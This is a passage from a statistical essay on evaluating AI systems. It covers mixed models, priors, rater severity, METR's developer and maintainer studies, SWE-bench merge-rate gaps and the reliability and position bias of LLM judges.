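The terms u₀ and u₁ are the task's own intercept and slope, and β₁ is the average effect of the quoted code, in percentage points. Lamberti kept the random slope in every fit, citing Barr and colleagues, because attempts at the same task were far from independent. For one model, the intraclass correlation of the differences between arms was 0.95, so 13 pairs of attempts at a task gave little more information than one pair.

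The linear model is also flawed, because it can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1 and its residuals cannot be normal when every outcome is 0 or 1. Lamberti fitted 89 linear mixed models to correctness and token counts, and 42 were singular, mostly because many tasks had identical outcomes in both arms. Lamberti used these models only as a check and based the conclusions on a sign-reversal test of the task averages.

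Infinite estimates are a somewhat weaker objection to the logistic model when it uses random task effects. They are unavoidable if each task has its own free parameter, but random effects treat all task difficulties as draws from a shared distribution, so the tasks with mixed results can keep the estimates finite. The fit would still depend heavily on the assumption that this distribution is normal, with few mixed results to test it.

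Another option, the *beta-binomial* model, draws each task's pass rate from a beta distribution, which can concentrate near 0 and 1. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) used one for GAIA, a benchmark of 165 agent tasks, where most tasks had pass rates of exactly 0 or 1 over repeated attempts. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) reports that a beta-binomial extension fit two other benchmarks markedly better.

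### Partial pooling and priors

Mixed models also change the estimates for individual repositories or raters. Suppose models pass 70 percent of tasks overall, but one repository with ten tasks has a pass rate of 90 percent. The repository may be easy, or ten tasks may not be enough to tell. *Partial pooling* moves its estimate towards the overall average, leaving it with a weight of

σ²(between) / [σ²(between) + σ²(within)/n]

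With a variance of 0.01 between repositories and 0.20 within them, the weight is one third, so the estimate is 77 percent. If the repository had 100 tasks, the weight would be 0.83 and the estimate 87 percent.

The weight depends on the variance between repositories, and three or four repositories provide very little information about that variance. A Bayesian model adds a *prior*, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. The prior keeps the estimate away from exactly zero and from implausibly large values. But when a facet has few levels, the prior can determine much of the estimate.

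HiBayES, a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, is built on such models. In its first worked example, Luettgau and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The statistical model gives each domain its own log-odds of a correct answer, drawn from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and standard deviation. The estimated pass rates were 0.47 for coding (95 percent interval 0.44 to 0.49) and 0.84 for reasoning (0.83 to 0.85).

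These intervals are close to the ordinary 95 percent intervals from the same counts, which run from 0.44 to 0.50 and from 0.83 to 0.85, so the hierarchical model hardly changed them. Luettgau and colleagues stress that the model's intervals are much wider than the ordinary standard errors, but most of that difference comes from comparing a 95 percent interval with a single standard error. The model also has no term for passages, so it doesn't account for reasoning questions that share one.

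The hierarchy matters more for the overall score. Pooling all the questions gives 0.78, mostly because reasoning has five times as many questions, while the hierarchical model puts the overall level midway between the domains, which is a different and arguably better estimand. Its uncertainty depends on how much domains vary, which is hard to estimate from only two. The prior that Luettgau and colleagues chose gives a 95 percent chance that the standard deviation among domains is below 0.2 in log-odds, or about five percentage points near a pass rate of one half. The two observed domains alone suggest a standard deviation of 1.26. By our arithmetic, the value that best fits the prior and data together is about 0.35, so the prior makes the overall score look several times more precise than the data alone would. A looser prior would be safer here, and with so few domains, evaluators should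 publish the result under more than one prior.

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) gives an example of how strongly a prior can influence a comparison. Two simulated models have identical scores on two large tests, but on a small test of 200 questions, model A gets 100 right and model B gets 115. A bootstrap interval for A's average lead runs from −5.9 to +1.0 points. A Bayesian model narrows it to between −2.1 and −0.3, correctly identifying B as better. But the prior was equivalent to about 4,000 earlier answers per test and already put B 2.5 points ahead. If B had also scored 100 on the small test, the Bayesian interval would still have excluded zero.

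Priors are most useful when evaluators can justify them with earlier data. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work on five laboratory tasks with either internet access alone or internet access and language models. No single task showed a significant difference between the groups. A hierarchical model fitted afterwards, with partial pooling across tasks and an effect for each participant, estimated that language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Pooling made better use of sparse results, but the estimate for a typical task is still based on only five tasks.

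Luettgau and colleagues also propose calling two models equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unsafe because a model tested on ten questions will have an interval wide enough to contain many others. To show equivalence, an evaluator should compute an interval for the difference between the models and check that it excludes any gap large enough to matter. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces the evalstats package, agrees that Bayesian methods are appealing for small studies but uses a frequentist framework and leaves a Bayesian version to future work.

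### METR's developer trials

Random slopes matter just as much when the participants are people. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced developers for METR. The developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and a simulated coin toss decided for each task whether they could use AI. Becker and colleagues then fitted

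ln(time) = α + β × AI + δ × ln(forecast) + error

where the forecast is the developer's own estimate, made before the toss, of how long the task would take without AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI allowed, and METR (2026) gives the confidence interval as 2 to 39 percent. On the log scale, this is an effect of 0.174 with a standard error of about 0.079.

That standard error assumes independent errors with equal variance. Becker and colleagues also computed standard errors that allow unequal variances, and these were almost the same size. They tried a simple ratio of average times with a bootstrap interval, and regressions with other control variables, including one regression with a separate intercept for each developer. All of these gave similar estimates of the slowdown.

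None of those checls includes a developer slope, which would let the effect of AI differ between developers. An intercept accounts for some people working faster than others, but most of that difference cancels anyway because every developer worked under both conditions. Each task was randomized separately, so the published interval is reasonable for these 16 developers on tasks like theirs. For experienced developers in general, we have to add the variance of the slopes divided by 16 to the variance of the estimate, if everyone did equally many tasks. A standard deviation of 0.16 among the slopes, or roughly 16 percent in completion time, would be enough to bring the lower end of the interval down to zero.

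Unlike the original study, METR's follow-up with late-2025 tools suggested that AI saved time. Returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took an estimated 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the follow-up data with a random intercept and a random slope for each developer. The average time saving was 7 percent, compared with 6 percent from an ordinary regression, and the developer who gained most saved 25 percent. That 25 percent suggests that developers differ, because partial pooling had already pulled it towards the average. But the reanalysis reports no intervals, and the largest of many estimates is partly due to luck.

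The follow-up's main weakness is that some developers declined to take part or held back tasks because they did not want to work without AI, and no choice of random effects can correct for this. METR thinks late-2025 AI probably sped developers up, possibly by much more than estimated, and is redesigning the study.

### Mixed models or cluster-robust errors

Cluster-robust standard errors require only that clusters be independent, so they account for an omitted random slope if the clusters are coarse enough. They become unreliable with few clusters. Mixed models also require the right terms and roughly the right distributions, but they handle crossed facets and missing scores in a single fit and estimate the variance components needed for a D-study.

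The two approaches can also give different point estimates. Suppose a benchmark has 230 tasks from one repository and 30 from each of nine others, and model A leads by 2 points in the large repository and by 8 in the rest. A plain average over tasks gives a lead of 5.2 points, and clustering changes the error bar but not the estimate. A mixed model whose slopes vary widely across repositories weights the repositories almost equally and gives a lead close to 7.4. Both estimates are correct, the first for this mix of tasks and the second for a typical repository. Evaluators should choose between them before seeing the results, so that the choice doesn't depend on which estimate is more favorable.

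*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which also promotes HiBayES, compared a cluster bootstrap with hierarchical Bayesian models. On an agent benchmark, the Bayesian estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates. This stability is useful when each run is expensive, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, since a strong prior would make any estimate stable.

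Lamberti's experiment allows a more direct comparison because each result has several analyses. The main mixed models gave the same conclusion as the sign-reversal test in 80 of 89 comparisons, and the cluster-robust regressions did in 73. For instance, Claude Opus produced 14.7 percent fewer output tokens on a typical task when the comments quoted the code. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.014 from the sign-reversal test, 0.011 from the mixed model and 0.25 from the cluster-robust regression. The regression's standard errors were large because a few answers were extremely long.

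For Llama 3.1, a small open model, the mixed models were more conservative than the sign-reversal test. In three comparisons, Llama 3.1 was never correct in one arm and was correct in 8.5 percent of runs in the other, with all the successes on 9 of 18 tasks. Under the sign-reversal test, nine differences in the same direction would occur by chance only once in 256 times. The mixed models also accounted for how unevenly the effect was spread across tasks, and they showed no significant difference. Lamberti concluded that the evidence for these effects was not strong.

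## Human raters and the pull-request study

The rater terms in a mixed model account for several differences in how people grade. Some raters are strict with every AI model, some favour one model's style, and many would mark the same answer differently on another day. The size of these differences depends heavily on the task and the raters' training, and few studies measure favouritism.

### Strict and lenient raters

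A rater's strictness, usually called *severity*, is the easiest of these differences to estimate because it shifts all of that rater's marks. In *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), 221 practitioners of language education rated a new benchmark's tasks and scoring criteria on a five-point scale. Severity accounted for 27 percent of the variance in ratings of how authentic the tasks were and 33 percent in ratings of how adequate the criteria were. In both cases the standard deviation among raters was about 0.4 points, a tenth of the scale's four-point range.

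These shares may not apply to ordinary scoring, because the practitioners were rating the benchmark's materials rather than models' answers. The mixed model also included a term for raters but not for items, so the remaining 67 to 73 percent includes differences in item quality along with all other unexplained variation. Because Edgell and colleagues matched practitioners to areas they knew, some raters may seem lenient partly because the tasks in their areas were better.

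Severity differences of this size make the published error bars too narrow. The average authenticity rating was 4.42, with a 95 percent interval from 4.38 to 4.46, which is what 1,447 independent ratings would give. But the ratings came from 221 people, or about 6.5 each, and the intraclass correlation was 0.265. The design effect is therefore about 1 + 5.5 × 0.265 = 2.5, and the interval should be about 4.36 to 4.48, or wider if some people rated many more items than others. The conclusion still holds because the corrected interval is well above the target of 4.0.

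Physicians differ less in severity. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer met a particular criterion in HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark. Severity accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variance, or a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points among physicians. Its effect on a model's score depends on how the marking is divided. If one physician marked all of the model's answers, severity would typically shift the score by 6.6 points, however many answers there were, but spreading the work evenly over all 186 would reduce the error to about half a point.

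Trained essay markers can be even closer in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that, in the essay sets where the comparison was possible, the two trained people who marked each set differed in average severity by only 0.7 to 1.0 percent of the score range. The raters in Brennan's Californian science data were similarly close. Neither group is typical of the raters in an evaluation that asks experts for their professional opinion.

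### Disagreement about particular answers

In HealthBench, differences between criteria accounted for 15.8 percent of the variance, and 81.8 percent was residual. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the residual to physicians reacting differently to particular cases (a case is one answer paired with one criterion) and to individual physicians being inconsistent. But their mixed model has no term for the case, so the residual also includes real differences between answers in whether they meet the criterion.

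For pass/fail marks, the variance within a case is half the chance that two physicians disagree about it. That chance was about 22 percent, so the variance within cases is about 0.11, out of a total of 0.181. By this rough calculation, about 58 percent of the total variance comes from disagreement and inconsistency between physicians marking the same case, and about 23 percent comes from real differences between cases. Each physician marked a case only once, so we can't tell how much of the 58 percent is inconsistency.

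Disagreement about cases accounts for much more of the variance than severity does (58 percent against 2.4 percent), but it adds less error to an average score. If one physician marks 1,000 answers, the variance from disagreement is divided by 1,000 and contributes an error of about 1 point. The variance from severity is not divided, because the same physician marks every answer, so it contributes 6.6 points.

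Evaluators can reduce some of this disagreement by writing better cases. When a case lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing context explained only about 3 percent of the variance in disagreement. Removing harsh or lenient physicians helps even less. When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

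Neither of these studies measured favouritism, since neither included a term for the interaction between raters and AI models. Favouritism is also hard to isolate in Chatbot Arena, despite its millions of votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds patterns in the votes that a single score per model can't explain. Differing tastes among voters are one possible cause, but Arena's data cannot separate them from the effect of showing a voter two similar answers. This gap matters because favouritism, unlike severity, does not cancel when the same raters compare two models.

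### Voters who become stricter

Rater severity can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only votes between models whose versions never changed, such as dated releases and models with fixed open weights. Voters saw two anonymous answers and could pick one, call a tie or say that both were bad. The average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1 percent, and for the same pair of models the share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

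A change in who was voting could produce the same pattern, so Chen and colleagues followed individual voters, whom they identified by network address. The same voter judging the same pair became harsher by 2.30 points a month. People who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Harshness still rose after the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of prompts, and it rose during periods when the site's interface did not change. Preferences between models were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

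This drift has little effect on a comparison of two models that people judge in the same month. But it biases a trend if people rate each model when it comes out, because later models face stricter voters. On Arena as a whole, 19.4 percent of votes were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6 percent in August 2024. Judged by that share alone, the models had not improved, but Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from the end of the period would score 78 percent against an average model from the start.

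Votes on unchanged reference models can correct the bias, which adding more voters would not do. Chen and colleagues used votes on other models to estimate how harsh voters were each month, then subtracted that estimate from a model's own results. This reduced the average drift from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

### METR's maintainer study

SWE-bench Verified uses real issues from open-source projects and counts an agent's patch as correct if it passes a set of tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush (METR, 2026) asked whether the people who run those projects would accept patches that pass. A pull request (PR) is a proposal to merge a change into a project's main code.

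METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. These are 3 of the benchmark's 12 repositories and supply 95 of its 500 issues. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The newest of these models dates from 2025, so the results apply to agents well behind today's.

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They were not told which patches were which. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. In scikit-learn, METR split the patches at random between the two maintainers.

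The main analysis counts every patch that failed the tests as a rejection. The study used the 31 failed patches to check this assumption. They covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of them. Correcting for such errors gave similar results.

The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches. METR treated this as a baseline for noise in the maintainers' decisions and divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a merge rate of 34 percent gets an adjusted score of 50. The table shows how far the automated score exceeded the merge rate and how much faster it rose each year. Standard errors are in brackets.

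| Analysis | Gap, points | Difference in trend, points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for the human baseline | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Adjusted, only models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |

METR calls the gap strong evidence that test results overstate how many patches maintainers would merge, but it calls the difference in trend weak evidence. It also lists several limits of the study. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers revise their work after review. The maintainers lacked the automated checks they normally use. All the patches came from one benchmark and one scaffold. METR also suspects that better prompting could fix many of the code quality problems.

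Each maintainer saw several patches for the same issue, which might have made later reviews harsher. METR arranged the reviews in waves, with at most one patch per issue in each wave. In a regression, the chance of acceptance rose by 1.6 percentage points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7, so there was no sign that later reviews were harsher. A slow drift in standards, like that among Arena voters, is also unlikely to explain the trend, because all the reviews belong to one study.

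### What the patch-level bootstrap omits

METR computed its intervals with a bootstrap that resamples individual patches, which treats the five models' patches for one issue as five independent observations. The unadjusted gap, which is the share of all patches that passed the tests but that maintainers would not merge, illustrates this. With about 475 patches, the pass/fail formula, which also assumes independence, gives a standard error of √(0.349 × 0.651/475), or 2.2 points, the same as the published value.

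Patches for the same issue probably aren't independent. If an issue has weak tests, several models may pass with patches that a maintainer would reject. With five patches per issue, the design effect cannot exceed 5, so the standard error of the adjusted gap is at most 2.7 × √5 = 6.0 points for these three repositories. Even then, the gap would be four standard errors from zero.

Treating patches as independent can have the opposite effect on the trend, making its error bar too wide. All five models attempted the same issues, so anything about an issue that affects them equally cancels out of the slope, as in any other contrast. Resampling patches separately breaks up those matched sets. METR notes that its error bar for the trend excludes chance variation in which models were in the study.

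### Uncertainty in the human baseline

METR also says its intervals leave out uncertainty in the 68 percent baseline. With 47 patches, the baseline has a standard error of √(0.68 × 0.32/47), or 6.8 percentage points, a tenth of its value.

The effect on the gap depends on the average merge rate, which we can work out from the two published gaps. The unadjusted gap is the pass rate minus the merge rate, and the adjusted gap divides the merge rate by 0.68 before subtracting it. Solving for both rates gives a pass rate of 57.6 percent and a merge rate of 22.7 percent, or 33.4 percent after adjustment. A 10 percent error in the baseline therefore moves the gap by about 3.3 points. Combining this with METR's 2.7 gives a standard error of √(2.7² + 3.3²) = 4.3.

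The Wilson interval for the baseline runs from 54 to 80 percent. The gap would be 16 points if the true baseline were 54 percent and 29 points if it were 80 percent. To save time, METR had the maintainers review only a random half of the human patches. Reviewing the rest would have narrowed that range with modest extra work.

It is also unclear what the baseline measures. All 47 patches had once been good enough to merge, and the maintainers rated them on average as 90 percent of the way to being mergeable. Many were evidently so close to the borderline that a small difference in opinion could change a yes to a no. Similarly, the practitioners in Edgell and colleagues' study passed expert reference answers on only 80.9 percent of the criteria, when the expected figure was close to 100. In both cases, the shortfall could come from strict raters, inconsistent raters or real flaws in the reference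 work.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept bad patches. If they sometimes accept bad ones, the adjusted merge rate is too high and the true gap is larger than 24.2 points. However, METR acknowledges that maintainers may have recognised human patches already in their projects, which would have raised the baseline and made the gap look too large. The 3.3 points include only the random variation from drawing 47 patches, not these two biases.

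### Recalculating from three repositories

The error bars so far don't account for the choice of repositories. METR published results for each repository, which we can use to estimate how uncertain the gap and the trend are for repositories in general. We calculated the last three columns ourselves, weighting the repositories equally and using the t distribution with two degrees of freedom, for which the 95 percent multiplier is 4.3.

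| Estimate | scikit-learn | Sphinx | pytest | Average | SE between repositories | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, points | 18.3 (4.6) | 23.3 (4.1) | 43.1 (5.2) | 28.2 | 7.6 | −4 to 61 |
| Difference in trend, points per year | −12.1 (10.0) | 21.4 (7.6) | 23.7 (10.5) | 11.0 | 11.6 | −39 to 61 |

The average gap of 28.2 points is larger than METR's overall figure of 24.2 because METR gives each patch equal weight and pytest apparently has less than a third of the patches. The standard error of 7.6 is nearly three times METR's 2.7, and the larger multiplier widens the interval further.

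The gaps vary more across the three repositories than chance in the sampling of patches would explain. Their variance is 172, of which the published standard errors within repositories would account for only about 22. The remaining variance of about 150 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12 points between repositories. This estimate is rough because it rests on three repositories, but it suggests that the gap in one project is a poor guide to the size of the gap in another.

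The interval for the gap includes zero, but its lower end shouldn't be given too much weight. An interval from three observations is bound to be wide, and there is other reason to think tests miss things maintainers care about. The maintainers often rejected patches for code quality, and tests don't check style or adherence to a project's conventions. Other projects probably have similar standards.

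A gap in all three repositories is informative only because of the adjustment. Maintainers can only remove patches from the set that passed the tests, so the unadjusted gap cannot be negative. If they mistakenly rejected one patch in each repository and accepted all the others, all three unadjusted gaps would still be positive. The adjusted gap can be negative, and is positive only when maintainers accept a smaller share of test-passing AI patches than of human patches. Overall, they accepted 39 percent of the AI patches that passed and 68 percent of the human ones.

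If all three repositories share the 68 percent baseline, an error in it shifts their gaps in the same direction and doesn't show up in the spread between them. Including that error raises the standard error from 7.6 to about 8 points. If each repository has its own baseline, each baseline comes from only about 16 human patches and has a standard error of about 12 points. The spread between repositories then already includes the baseline error, but the brackets in the table are too small.

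### One maintainer per repository

The gap in pytest is more than twice the gap in scikit-learn. Agents may write worse patches for pytest, the project may have higher standards, or its one reviewer may be stricter than most of the project's other maintainers. The data are not enough to separate these explanations, because one person reviewed every pytest patch and no patches from other projects. Repository and rater are confounded in Sphinx too.

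The standard error of 7.6 is still valid for a claim about other projects, each with its own maintainer, because the spread between repositories includes differences between both projects and reviewers. But we can't separate the two, so we shouldn't rank the three projects by how well agents serve them, and we can't say how much a second pytest maintainer would have changed the result.

We can learn a little more from scikit-learn, where METR assigned patches at random to two maintainers. A difference between their acceptance rates would be evidence that one was stricter than the other. But each patch had only one review, so even there we can't tell how often the two would have disagreed about the same patch. Adding more issues from these repositories would not help with either problem.

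British exam boards avoid this by having two or more people mark a sample of the scripts as part of routine monitoring. Bimpeh, Pointer and colleagues (2020) showed in *Evaluating human scoring using generalizability theory* how to estimate rater variance from such data, even though markers overlap irregularly. METR could have made a similar estimate if two maintainers of the same project had both reviewed a small sample of patches. The section on study designs compares ways of assigning raters.

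### The difference in trend

The evidence that merge rates rose more slowly than test scores was already weak, and it disappears in the recalculation. Test scores rose faster than merge rates by more than 20 points a year in Sphinx and pytest, but merge rates rose faster by 12 points a year in scikit-learn. The standard error between repositories is larger than the average difference. Even for these three repositories, the result depends on which models are included. Without GPT-5, which METR's analysis of leading models also leaves out, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

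Uncertainty in the baseline matters less here. The published figures imply that test scores rose by 28.0 points a year and unadjusted merge rates by 12.5. After adjustment, a 10% error in the baseline changes the difference in trend by about 1.8 points a year, which raises the standard error of that difference only from 5.5 to 5.8.

Even if the difference in trend were real, a widening gap in percentage points would not be evidence that agents are getting better at passing tests without getting better at writing acceptable code. If maintainers always accepted 39 percent of the patches that pass the tests, a 28-point rise in the pass rate would raise the merge rate by only 11 points. The gap would widen even though the passing patches were no worse than before. In METR's data, the merge rate rose by 12.5 points, so the share of passing patches that maintainers accept grew slightly, if it changed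 at all.

METR also expressed the results as time horizons, the length of task a model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. The 95 percent interval for the difference in doubling time ran from −158 to 2 months, which METR considers too wide to take seriously.

### The narrower claim

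METR's 2.7 and our 7.6 are standard errors for different claims. The table sets out the options for the gap.

| What the standard error allows for | Gap | SE |
|---|---|---|
| Patches, treated as independent | 24.2 | 2.7 |
| Patches and the human baseline | 24.2 | 4.3 |
| The same, if an issue's five patches were perfectly correlated | 24.2 | 6.9 |
| Repositories with their maintainers | 28.2 | 7.6 |
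| Repositories with their maintainers, and a shared baseline | 28.2 | about 8 |

The first three rows treat the repositories and maintainers as fixed. They matter as well as the last two, even to readers with no interest in these three particular projects, because METR set out to test a naive reading of benchmark scores, which is that a model scoring 60 percent can resolve 60 percent of real issues to a maintainer's satisfaction. A few well-known projects where this reading fails badly are enough to show that it is unsafe, even if they don't represent all others.

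Treating a facet as fixed is legitimate "only for the narrower claim", as Kishore writes of a panel of language models. Here the narrower claim covers only the four maintainers and three repositories in the study. For them the gap is secure, at least 3.5 standard errors from zero under every assumption in the first three rows. METR's interval is too narrow even for this claim, because it omits the baseline and treats patches for the same issue as independent, but neither problem threatens the conclusion.

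A claim about SWE-bench Verified as a whole lies between the two. The study covered 3 of the benchmark's 12 repositories, so the usual correction for sampling a finite population multiplies the variance by 1 − 3/12. That lowers the standard error from 7.6 to 6.6 and gives an interval of roughly 0 to 56 points. This correction assumes the three repositories were drawn at random, but the selection depended on who answered METR's emails. METR shows that its 95 issues have almost the same test pass rates as all 500. That is reassuring about the automated scores, but it is little evidence of how maintainers of the other nine projects would have judged the patches.

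METR's summary that maintainers would reject roughly half of test-passing patches is therefore reasonable as a description of these three projects, but as an estimate for software in general it is far less certain than the published error bars suggest.

### Later work

As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes* page, where the study appeared, listed no follow-up with more maintainers or newer models. The closest work is a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, which cites METR's results as part of its motivation. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks created with maintainers of 36 repositories, who wrote down what a patch must do for them to merge it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a later version still grades patches with hidden tests and a rubric written by maintainers.

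Having 36 repositories instead of three would reduce the standard error of the average from about 7 points to 2 if results varied between repositories with a standard deviation of 12 points, as we roughly estimated from METR's data. Written criteria also keep a maintainer's judgments consistent from one patch to the next, although the language models that apply some of the criteria introduce their own errors. Differences in severity remain, because a strict maintainer writes strict criteria, which then apply to every patch for that task. FrontierCode's scores can't be used to update METR's 24.2 points, because they come from different tasks and from criteria fixed in advance rather than from maintainers reviewing each patch.

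## Language models as raters

Language models now do much of the rating on benchmarks with open-ended answers. An evaluator can easily have an LLM judge rate every answer five times, which few human raters would agree to do. Averaging these ratings reduces the effect of the judge's inconsistency, but not the effect of its severity or its bias toward certain answers, because these stay the same from call to call.

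### Repeated calls

An LLM judge's individual verdicts can be unstable even when its average is stable. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' fixed answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts in three runs, with identical instructions and temperature zero. One model scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. Between two runs, however, the verdict (win, tie or loss) changed on an average of 21.2 percent of prompts. The changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Repeating the run therefore adds little precision to the average, but it matters to anyone who uses the individual verdicts, for example to train a model.

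Different judge models agree with each other less than one model agrees with itself across runs. Yorke found a kappa of 0.76 between runs of GPT-4.1 but only 0.44 to 0.55 between GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Taking a majority vote over repeated calls also helps little, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that the errors of repeated calls on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. By the design-effect formula, five calls with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.95) = 1.04 independent calls, and five calls to a MiniMax judge are equivalent to about 1.3.

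A judge can be highly consistent and still be unfair. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. A fair judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B missed an even split by 19 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5, although both had a test-retest reliability above 0.95.

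### The ceiling for a single judge

A judge's favouritism limits how high the generalizability coefficient can go, and adding items does not raise that limit (see the section on variance components). Anand measured the limit with about 350,000 judgments of 42 systems. Nine judges marked each answer three times from 0 to 5, using one general rubric. Six were current models, and the other three were a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a copy of one of the six accessed through a different provider.

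| Item set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.80, from the nine | Judges needed for 0.80, from the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Items selected to separate systems | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 items and three markings per answer. With judges like the nine, no single judge reaches the conventional threshold of 0.80 on any item set, however many items it marks. With judges like the six, a single judge can reach it on three of the four sets. The fourth, MT-Bench, falls just short, but its interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true ceiling could be above or below the threshold.

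Anand treats the six current judges as the main panel, because no one would choose the other three for a real evaluation. That seems right, but it means that a ceiling depends on the population of judges as well as the benchmark. The six are also a narrow sample of current judges, since they come from only two developers. Anand is the study's sole author and shares the data only on request, so the exact figures need replication. There would be a ceiling whatever the exact figures, because it follows from the algebra.

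### Rubrics and scales

Changing the instructions can help as much as adding judges. Anand rescored MT-Bench answers using the benchmark's own template, 1-to-10 scale, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. With the same systems, items and judges, systems' share of the variance rose from 4.8 to 8.4 percent, and the single-judge ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798. The number of judges needed to reach 0.80 fell from 18 to 3. All three changes were made at once, so we can't tell which made the difference.

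Some of the apparent favouritism in scores comes from how judges use the scale. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models marked one another's MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10. The five models' averages ranged from 7.2 to 9.9 when Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, but only from 7.9 to 8.0 when Qwen 2.5 7B was. A judge that uses so little of the scale shrinks the gaps between models' scores, which adds to the model-rater component even if all the judges rank the models in the same order.

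Qwen also tied for first in its own ratings, although the panel as a whole ranked it last. Zhu and colleagues consider this consistent with self-preference. But Qwen's five average ratings were within 0.15 points of one another, about the margin of error, so they may not have distinguished the models. Anand found that self-preference explained only 0.8 to 4.8 percent of the model-rater component.

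### Pairwise comparisons and position bias

Asking judges which of two answers is better avoids differences in how they use a rating scale. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 items. The single-judge ceiling was 0.986 after averaging over both presentation orders, and 0.954 to 0.974 without the oldest models.

The advantage over scoring is less certain than it looks from these figures. Anand points out that even the low ends of the pairwise intervals, 0.93 for all systems and 0.82 for the newer ones, are above the ceilings for scores, which is true for the nine-judge panel. With the six current judges, however, three of the four ceilings for scores exceed 0.82. The pairwise test also used fewer systems and judges than the main study.

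Pairwise comparison adds a new facet, the position of each answer. Systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first than when it came second. Anand notes that this difference is larger than the median gain of 7.0 points in 53 published win-rate comparisons. However, always coming first raises a system's win rate only 4.3 points above its average over both orders. If two systems are compared against the same baseline and always appear in the same position, the average advantage cancels out.

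Systems differ in how much they gain from coming first, and these differences don't cancel. The gain had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across systems and a maximum of 25, though some of this must be sampling noise, since each system had about 20 usable items. Because position has only two levels, evaluators can cover the whole facet by judging every pair in both orders, whereas they can never cover all possible judges or items.

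Position bias varies widely among judges, even within a model family. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the deviation from an even split was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.3 for GPT-5.4, so a capable judge can still have position bias.

### Published improvements and detectable differences

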